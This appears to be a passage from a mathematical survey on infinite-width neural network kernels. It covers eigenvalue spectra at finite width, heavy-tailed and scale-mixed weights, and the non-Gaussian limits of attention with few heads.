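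The eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_P$ of $K^1$ should all be close to 1. But the sum of $(\lambda_i-1)^2$ equals the sum of the squared entries of $K^1-I$, so

$$\mathbb E\,\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^P(\lambda_i-1)^2=\frac1P\Big(P\cdot\frac2n+P(P-1)\cdot\frac1n\Big)=\frac{P+1}n.$$

At $P/n=0.25$, the eigenvalues have a root-mean-square deviation of 0.5 from 1. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives their limiting distribution as $P$ and $n$ grow with $P/n\to\gamma\le1$. In this limit the eigenvalues fill the interval from $(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2$ to $(1+\sqrt\gamma)^2$, which is 0.25 to 2.25 for $\gamma=0.25$. If $P$ exceeds $n$, the matrix has at least $P-n$ zero eigenvalues, although its entrywise limit is invertible.

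ReLU behaves in much the same way. With orthogonal inputs and pre-activation variance 1, the limiting kernel has $1/2$ on the diagonal and $1/(2\pi)$ elsewhere. For 1,000 inputs, this kernel has one eigenvalue of about 159, and the others all equal 0.34. With 4,000 units, the large eigenvalue remains separate from the others, which spread from 0.085 to 0.77. Relative to 0.34, this spread is as wide as in the linear case.

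Random-matrix theorists have worked out the spectrum for many nonlinear layers when width and number of inputs grow in proportion. Guionnet and Piccolo (2025) review this work in *Global Law of Conjugate Kernel Random Matrices with Heavy-Tailed Weights*. Pennington and Worah first derived the eigenvalue distribution for Gaussian weights and Gaussian data, with the input dimension growing at the same rate. Péché then showed that the nonlinear matrix is asymptotically equivalent to a linear one with an independent Gaussian matrix added. For nonrandom data, Louart, Liao and Couillet found that the spectrum matches that of an ordinary sample covariance matrix, as in the linear example. Guionnet and Piccolo extend the theory to heavy-tailed weights with smooth, bounded, odd nonlinearities, where the eigenvalue distribution still converges to a fixed one but has a different shape.

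These results show that when $P$ is comparable to $n$, the kernel's eigenvalue distribution is still nearly the same in every draw, but it differs from that of $K^1_\infty$. *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (2025) uses the name "ultra-wide" only for the regime where the width far exceeds both the number of inputs and their dimension, and the law of large numbers gives the limiting kernel matrix.

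### How wide a layer must be

In the linear example, the last column of the table is the average diagonal entry of the inverse kernel, which should be 1. Its exact value is $n/(n-P-1)$ when $n>P+1$, so it is close to 1 only when $n$ is much larger than $P$.

| $P/n$ | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue | Mean diagonal entry of the inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.003 |
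| 0.01 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 1.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | Infinite |

To keep every eigenvalue within 10 per cent of its limit, the layer needs about 420 units per input, or 420,000 units for 1,000 inputs. About 3,500 units are enough to keep every entry within 0.1 of its limit with 95 per cent probability, because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of $P$. The average of the inverse is within 10 per cent of its limit at about 11 units per input, but the inverse is much less accurate in individual directions.

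As $P/n$ approaches 1, the smallest eigenvalue approaches zero, so the norm of the inverse diverges. Novak and colleagues encountered the same ill-conditioning when they estimated kernels from finite networks.

Kernel regression inverts $K+\sigma_\varepsilon^2I$ rather than $K$, and the noise variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ makes the problem less severe. In the identity example with $\sigma_\varepsilon^2=0.1$, the exact kernel fits 91 per cent of the target in every direction, since $1/1.1=0.91$. At $P/n=0.25$, the finite network's kernel fits between 71 and 96 per cent, depending on the direction. With less noise, the two kernels' fits to the training points get closer, but the weights on the training targets become less accurate.

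The identity is a hard case because all its eigenvalues matter equally. Most kernels on real data have a few large eigenvalues and many small ones, and regression is insensitive to directions whose eigenvalue is far below the noise. A better measure than $P$ is then the effective dimension

$$D=\sum_{i=1}^P\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\sigma_\varepsilon^2},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are now the eigenvalues of the limiting kernel. For a linear layer, standard bounds on sample covariance matrices give a relative error in $K+\sigma_\varepsilon^2I$ of order $\sqrt{D/n}$ when $D<n$. The identity with 1,000 inputs and noise variance 0.1 has $D=909$. A kernel with 20 eigenvalues of 40 and 980 eigenvalues of 0.001 has $D\approx30$, and a few thousand units may be enough for it.

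Some theorems seem to avoid any dependence on $P$ because of how they normalise the matrix. Terjék and González-Sánchez prove operator-norm convergence of the tangent kernel without requiring a width proportional to $P$, but they first divide the matrix by $P$. This cancels the factor of $P$ between the largest entry and the operator norm, but it also divides every eigenvalue by $P$. In the identity example with 1,000 inputs, the eigenvalues become 0.001, so an error of 0.00125 is larger than the eigenvalues themselves. Such a bound is informative about the leading eigenvalues but can be useless for the inverse.

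### The bound of October 2026

Wiederhold and colleagues address the number of inputs directly, though for the distribution of the outputs rather than the kernel. For a network with one hidden layer, they show that the Basteri–Trevisan bound becomes

$$\mathcal W_2\le C\sqrt{\frac Pn},$$

where $C$ depends on neither $P$ nor $n$. They conclude that the width must grow faster than the number of inputs for the bound to be informative.

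This is more pessimistic than necessary. The distance adds up squared errors over all $P$ outputs, and the length of the output vector grows like $\sqrt P$. The error per input is at most $C/\sqrt n$, and their rate for whole functions relies on this bound.

The bound requires the smallest positive eigenvalue of the limiting covariance to be at least a constant times $P$. Because the sum of the eigenvalues is at most proportional to $P$, only a bounded number of them can be positive. The condition therefore fails for every strictly positive definite kernel. Wiederhold and colleagues verify the condition for polynomial nonlinearities on regular grids of inputs, where the kernel's rank is at most the number of monomials (66 for a quadratic nonlinearity and 10 input coordinates).

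In this case the kernel itself is also easier to control than the factor of $\sqrt P$ suggests. Each hidden unit computes a combination of the same 66 monomials, so

$$K^1=V\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nc_ic_i^\top\Big)V^\top,$$

where the fixed matrix $V$ lists the monomials at each input and $c_i$ contains unit $i$'s 66 coefficients. All the randomness is in the $66\times66$ average, whose size does not depend on $P$. The relative error of the kernel's positive eigenvalues therefore stays small for any number of inputs if $n$ is large enough. The bound and the identity example describe opposite extremes, one with a fixed number of directions to estimate and the other with a new direction for every input.

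### Depth and inputs together

In a deep linear network, the eigenvalue errors of successive layers accumulate. One step of the kernel is exactly

$$K^{l+1}=(K^l)^{1/2}\,S_l\,(K^l)^{1/2},$$

where $S_l$ is an independent copy of the single-layer kernel with limit $I$. If we start from the identity, each layer raises the average squared eigenvalue by about $P/n$, as long as $L/n$ is small. After $L$ layers the eigenvalues have variance of about

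$$\tau=\frac{LP}n.$$

Li, de Dios Pont and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Dyson Brownian Motions and the Free Log-Normal Limit*, find the full distribution. They call it the free log-normal law because it arises from multiplying many large random matrices, just as the ordinary log-normal arises from multiplying many random numbers. It occupies the interval between the two values of

$$e^{\tau w}\Big(1+\frac1w\Big),\qquad w=\frac{-1\pm\sqrt{1+4/\tau}}2.$$

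They illustrate this with a simulation that has 200 inputs and five layers of 10,000 units. The width is 50 times the number of inputs and 2,000 times the depth, and $\tau$ is only 0.1. Yet the limiting eigenvalues range from 0.50 to 1.80 instead of all equalling 1. With a single layer of the same width, they would range from 0.74 to 1.30.

For one input, a deep network needs a width much larger than $L$. If all $P$ eigenvalues matter, it needs a width much larger than $LP$. To keep the eigenvalues within 10 per cent with ten layers and 1,000 inputs, each layer would need about four million units.

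The proof takes the limits in sequence. First, depth and width go to infinity in proportion, with the number of inputs fixed, which gives the covariance equation of Li, Nica and Roy without the nonlinear term. Then the number of inputs grows, with the time scale adjusted so that $\tau$ stays finite. Li, de Dios Pont and colleagues state explicitly that their theorem does not cover all three growing at once.

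## Networks whose hidden-layer kernel stays random at infinite width

The covariance that one layer passes to the next can remain random even as every hidden layer widens, with the depth and inputs fixed. This happens if the weights have infinite variance, if channels share a random factor, or if the network divides a sum by the square root of the number of terms instead of by the number of terms. More width does not remove the randomness in these cases, though it does reduce randomness caused by a narrow layer or by too much depth for the network's width.

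### Weights with infinite variance

A standard Cauchy variable $\omega$ has density $1/(\pi(1+\omega^2))$ and characteristic function $\mathbb E\,e^{\mathrm it\omega}=e^{-|t|}$. Its variance is infinite, and the average of $n$ independent copies is again a standard Cauchy variable, however large $n$ is. Suppose that a layer of $n$ units feeds the next layer through weights $\omega_{ij}/n$, without biases. For one input with fixed activations $y_j$,

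$$\mathbb E\big[e^{\mathrm itz_i}\mid y\big]=\prod_{j=1}^n e^{-|t|\,|y_j|/n}=e^{-s|t|},\qquad s=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n|y_j|.$$

Each pre-activation is therefore $s$ times a standard Cauchy variable.

To compare this with a Gaussian network, write each $\omega_{ij}$ as a ratio $g_{ij}/h_{ij}$ of independent standard normal variables. With the $h_{ij}$ held fixed, $z_i$ is Gaussian with variance

$$V_i=\frac1{n^2}\sum_{j=1}^n\frac{y_j^2}{h_{ij}^2}.$$

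With Gaussian weights, the corresponding variance is $\sigma_w^2K^l(x,x)$, which converges to a fixed value as the layers widen. Here, $1/h_{ij}^2$ has an infinite mean, so the law of large numbers gives no finite limit. Since $z_i$ has the same distribution as $s\,g/h$, $V_i$ has the same distribution as $s^2/h^2$ with a single standard normal $h$, and is just as random with a million units as with one. In a wide layer, the sum in $V_i$ is on average only about twice its largest term, so a few channels contribute most of it.

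The Cauchy distribution is one of the symmetric $\alpha$-stable distributions, which have characteristic function $e^{-|\sigma t|^\alpha}$ with $0<\alpha\le2$. The Gaussian has $\alpha=2$ and the Cauchy has $\alpha=1$. The weights now have to shrink like $n^{-1/\alpha}$. For several inputs and any vector $a$, the same calculation gives

$$\mathbb E\Big[\exp\Big(\mathrm i\sum_pa_pz_i(x_p)\Big)\,\Big|\,y\Big]=\exp\Big(-\frac{\sigma^\alpha}n\sum_{j=1}^n\Big|\sum_pa_p\,y_j(x_p)\Big|^\alpha\Big).$$

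For $\alpha=2$, the average on the right is $a^\top K^la$. For smaller $\alpha$, the kernel matrix no longer determines these averages, but each still converges to a constant if $\phi$ is bounded. The limit is then a stable process instead of a Gaussian one.

*Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks* (Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti, 2020) proved this for deep networks with stable weights. *α-Stable convergence of heavy-tailed infinitely-wide neural networks* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to other symmetric weights with power-law tails, and let all the widths grow together. The exponent $\alpha$ can differ between layers. Its main theorem assumes a bounded, continuous nonlinearity.

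Much of the Gaussian theory still holds in this setting. The channels of a layer become independent in the limit, because the dependence they get from the layers below averages out and each channel has its own large weights. With a bounded nonlinearity, even $K^l$ converges, since it averages bounded functions of nearly independent channels. The remaining randomness is in the variances $V_i$, which differ from channel to channel.

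With ReLU the kernel itself fails to converge. If $z_i$ is Cauchy, $\phi(z_i)^2$ has an infinite mean, and its average over the layer grows in proportion to the width, with a random coefficient. The average $s$ grows too, but more slowly. If $y$ is the ReLU of a Cauchy variable with scale $c$, then $\Pr(y>t)\approx c/(\pi t)$, and the mean of $y$ truncated at $n$ is about $(c/\pi)\log n$. An extra logarithm therefore restores a weak law:

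$$\frac1{n\log n}\sum_{j=1}^ny_j\xrightarrow{\;P\;}\frac c\pi.$$

The strong law fails here even if we add channels one at a time, because the probabilities that the $n$-th activation exceeds $n\log n$ sum to infinity. *Large-width asymptotics for ReLU neural networks with α-Stable initializations* (2022) finds the same correction for general $\alpha$. We have to divide a ReLU network's output by $(n\log n)^{1/\alpha}$ instead of $n^{1/\alpha}$ to obtain a stable limit. The paper also shows that the randomness of the initialisation persists during training in very wide networks.

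Many researchers are interested in these networks because a few channels dominate. According to *Deep Stable neural networks*, Neal was interested in stable weights in the 1990s because their contribution remains non-negligible in the limit and they can represent "hidden features". Stochastic gradient descent can also produce heavy-tailed weights. *Wide stable neural networks* (2024) describes a use in Bayesian inverse problems, which involve reconstructing an unknown function from indirect measurements. A heavy-tailed prior helps preserve sharp edges in the reconstruction.

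Guionnet and Piccolo consider networks with random inputs whose number and dimension grow with the width. They point out that heavy-tailed weights also make some units' activations strongly correlated, because two units with large weights on the same input coordinate respond to it in similar ways.

### One random scale for a whole layer

Heavy tails are not necessary for a random kernel. Take a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one input, and multiply all the weights into that layer by $\sqrt S$, where $S$ is a positive random variable with mean 1 and variance $v$, drawn once for the whole layer. Then

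$$K^1=S\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi(u_i)^2\xrightarrow{\;P\;}S\,k,\qquad k=K^0(x,x),$$

where the $u_i\sim\mathcal N(0,2k)$ are independent of each other and of $S$. Every term of the average contains the same $S$, so any two terms have covariance $vk^2$ at every width. The relative variance of the kernel is

$$r=(1+v)\Big(1+\frac5n\Big)-1.$$

If $S$ is $1/2$ or $3/2$ with equal probability, then $v=1/4$ and $r=0.25+6.25/n$. At width 1,000, $r$ is 0.256, and it stays above 0.25 at every finite width. In the infinite-width limit, the output has a kurtosis of 3.75, and the squares of two outputs have a correlation of 0.09.

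All the earlier theorems still apply once we fix $S$. In a ReLU network without biases, $S$ multiplies the whole limiting matrix, so the correlations between inputs are deterministic and only the overall scale is random. With tanh, the correlations would also be random, because a larger scale pushes more units towards saturation.

In *Scale Mixtures of Neural Network Gaussian Processes*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2021) put the random scale on the output weights instead. The hidden-layer kernels then converge as usual, but the output covariance is $\sigma_v^2K^L_\infty$, where $\sigma_v^2$ is random. The proof conditions on $\sigma_v^2$ and applies the master theorem for tensor programs, so it covers every architecture the theorem does. If $\sigma_v^2$ has an inverse gamma distribution with shape $a$ and scale $b$, the limit is a Student's $t$ process with $2a$ degrees of freedom, which has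 heavier tails than a Gaussian process.

A random scale can adapt to data, unlike a fixed kernel. Given noise-free targets $t$ at $P$ inputs, the posterior distribution of $\sigma_v^2$ is inverse gamma with

$$\text{shape }a+\frac P2\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{scale }b+\tfrac12\,t^\top(K^L_\infty)^{-1}t.$$

With $a=b=3$, the prior mean is 1.5. After observing ten targets with $t^\top(K^L_\infty)^{-1}t=40$, the posterior mean is about 3.3. The predicted values don't change, but their uncertainty increases.

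Gradient descent does not update the scale in this way. Lee, Yun and colleagues prove that if only the output layer is trained, wide networks have the usual Gaussian process mean, but their spread still depends on the prior distribution of $\sigma_v^2$. They consider the random scale an advantage. In their experiments, the heavy-tailed processes were more robust than the Gaussian ones to corrupted or out-of-distribution data, and performed about equally well on ordinary data.

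### A random scale for each unit

Lee, Ayed and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, study a model between these two. Each unit $j$ of a hidden layer has its own random variance $\lambda_j$, which it applies to all of its outgoing weights. The $\lambda_j$ are independent and identically distributed, and their sum converges in distribution as the layer widens. The covariance of the next pre-activations then depends on a weighted kernel,

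$$\tilde K(x,x')=\sum_{j=1}^n\lambda_j\,y_j(x)\,y_j(x'),$$

which equals $K^l$ if every $\lambda_j$ is $1/n$. Every channel of the next layer uses the same $\tilde K$, so the channels stay dependent if $\tilde K$ stays random.

In the Cauchy example, if all the weights leaving unit $j$ share one denominator $h_j$, instead of each having its own $h_{ij}$, every pre-activation still has exactly the same Cauchy distribution. But all channels now have the same conditional variance, so they no longer become independent.

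The table applies the model to one hidden ReLU layer with pre-activation variance 1, using distributions from Lee, Ayed and colleagues. In the first four rows, the variances add up to about 2 on average, as with He initialisation.

| Distribution of $\lambda_j$ | Limit of $\tilde K(x,x)$ | Relative variance of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Always $2/n$ | 1 | 0 |
| Inverse gamma, shape 2 and scale $2/n$ | 1 | 0 |
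| 1 with probability $2/n$, otherwise 0 | Sum over a Poisson number of units, 2 on average | 3 |
| Beta with parameters $1/n$ and $1/2$ | Chi-squared with one degree of freedom | 2 |
| $\pi^2U^2/n^2$ with $U$ half-Cauchy | Positive stable variable | Undefined (infinite mean) |

In the third row, about two units have nonzero outgoing weights, even if the layer has a million units. The output is exactly zero in 37 per cent of draws, because those units are all inactive or there are none. In the fourth row, the output is distributed as the product of two independent standard normal variables.

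The second row shows that a heavy-tailed $\lambda_j$ does not always make the kernel random. The inverse gamma variable here has infinite variance, but its mean is finite, which is enough for the weak law. Lee, Ayed and colleagues prove that the covariance becomes deterministic exactly when the largest $\lambda_j$ in each hidden layer goes to zero in probability. Otherwise, a layer's weighted kernel converges to

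$$a\,\mathcal C(\Sigma)+\sum_jT_j\,\phi(u_j)\,\phi(u_j)^\top,\qquad u_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma)\text{ independent},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance from the layer below and $a\ge0$ is a constant. The $T_j$ are the variances that stay non-negligible, and they form a Poisson process. The first term is the usual average over countless small contributions, and the second comes from individual units.

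For one input and a ReLU-like nonlinearity, Lee, Ayed and colleagues let all the widths grow together. For several inputs, their theorem is sequential and prescribes an order, with the first hidden layer going to infinity first. Apollonio, Franzina and Torrisi (2025), in *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights*, prove that the order does not matter under either of two conditions:

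- The nonlinearity is continuous and bounded.
- The nonlinearity is continuous with at most polynomial growth, and every hidden layer after the first has only finitely many non-negligible variances in the limit.

ReLU with half-Cauchy scales satisfies neither condition.

In fact, continuity and polynomial growth are enough, and the widths can grow simultaneously, because the short proof by Bassetti and colleagues for Gaussian weights carries over. Given the $\lambda_j$, replacing the previous layer's covariance with its limit changes the weighted kernel in expectation by at most their bound times $\sum_j\lambda_j$. This sum stays bounded in probability because it converges in distribution. Their induction also works when the limiting kernels are random, if convergence in distribution replaces convergence in probability.

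Apollonio and colleagues also condition on data with Gaussian noise. The posterior limit is again a Gaussian mixture, but the data change the probabilities of the different kernels. The formula requires the random kernel to be invertible with probability one. The example in the third row of the table doesn't meet this condition, because a layer with two live units gives a matrix of rank at most two.

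Lee, Ayed and colleagues argue for the random kernel. They consider independent outputs generally undesirable, and interpret the units with non-negligible weights as important hidden features. If $a=0$, a wide layer is also compressible, which means that removing any fixed proportion of its units, starting with the smallest variances, has a negligible effect on the output. With half-Cauchy scales, for example, the largest variance is typically about 8, and all but the hundred largest add up to about 0.04.

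### Attention scores

In a transformer, the input is a sequence of tokens, each represented by a vector. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token by multiplying its vector by three separate weight matrices. To update a token, it compares that token's query $q$ with each token's key $k$. For query and key vectors of dimension $n$, the standard score is

$$p=\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^nq_ik_i.$$

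The softmax function exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to 1. The head's output is an average of the value vectors, with these numbers as weights.

Suppose the $n$-dimensional queries and keys have independent random weights and coordinates of variance 1. The products $q_ik_i$ then have mean zero and variance 1. Dividing their sum by $n$ gives an average with variance $1/n$, and this average converges to zero by the weak law of large numbers. Dividing by $\sqrt n$ instead gives a score with variance 1 at every $n$, which converges to a Gaussian variable by the central limit theorem. For $n=64$, the standard deviation is 0.125 when dividing by $n$ and 1 when dividing by $\sqrt n$.

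Agazzi and colleagues use the $1/n$ scaling, for which their law of large numbers for kernels provides an error rate. They note that the $1/\sqrt n$ scaling would require a quantitative central limit theorem. A serious drawback of the $1/n$ scaling is that all scores go to zero at initialisation, so the softmax gives every token the same weight, whether or not its key matches the query.

*Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer* (Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi, 2025) derives the limit for the standard scaling with a fixed number of heads. The attention scores converge to Gaussian variables that are independent of the limits of the value vectors. Given the scores, the outputs are Gaussian, with a covariance that depends on the softmax weights. Every output coordinate uses the same random scores, so averaging over coordinates does not remove their randomness.

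Two uncorrelated tokens and one head are enough to see the effect. Let the two scores be independent standard normal variables $p_1$ and $p_2$, and let the values have variance 1. The conditional variance of the output is

$$V=A^2+(1-A)^2,\qquad A=\frac1{1+e^{-(p_1-p_2)}}.$$

It ranges from $1/2$, when the head weights both tokens equally, to nearly 1, when the head puts almost all its weight on one token. Numerical integration gives a mean of 0.64 and a relative variance of 0.040, so the output has a kurtosis of 3.12 at infinite width.

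Sakai and colleagues checked their limit in simulations with four tokens and 50,000 samples per distribution. With two heads, the distance between the simulated and limiting output distributions fell steadily as the width rose from 16 to 1,024. At width 256, scores with the $1/n$ scaling clustered tightly around zero, while those with the standard scaling stayed spread out.

### More heads

Attention layers usually have several heads with independent weights and add up their outputs. If we divide the sum by $\sqrt H$ for $H$ heads, its conditional variance is

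$$\frac1H\sum_{a=1}^HV_a,$$

where $V_a$ is the conditional variance of head $a$. Given the token vectors, the $V_a$ are independent and identically distributed, so this average converges to a constant as $H\to\infty$ and the output becomes Gaussian. The heads now do what the channels do in an ordinary layer. Hron and colleagues proved such a limit in 2020, with the number of heads and the width both going to infinity. As Sakai and colleagues report, they had also seen non-Gaussian outputs from a single head in simulations, and the kernel of their infinite-head limit improved results on some regression benchmarks.

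Hron and colleagues remove the surviving randomness to obtain a usable kernel. Sakai and colleagues want to keep it in the theory because practical transformers have between 1 and 128 heads, far fewer than the embedding dimension. They argue that the infinite-head limit differs significantly from attention with finitely many heads.

In the two-token example, this randomness matters mostly when there are very few heads. The relative variance is $0.040/H$, which is 0.005 for the eight heads of the original transformer. A ReLU layer of 1,000 units has the same relative variance, but widening the heads, unlike widening the ReLU layer, would not reduce it further.

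Sakai and colleagues' theorem covers a single attention layer whose weight matrices are all $n\times n$. Real heads use smaller matrices, and the number of heads often grows with the embedding dimension. In simulations with 64 dimensions per head and 1, 4 or 16 heads, the predicted distributions still closely matched the simulated ones. Extending the proof to several attention layers remains an open problem.
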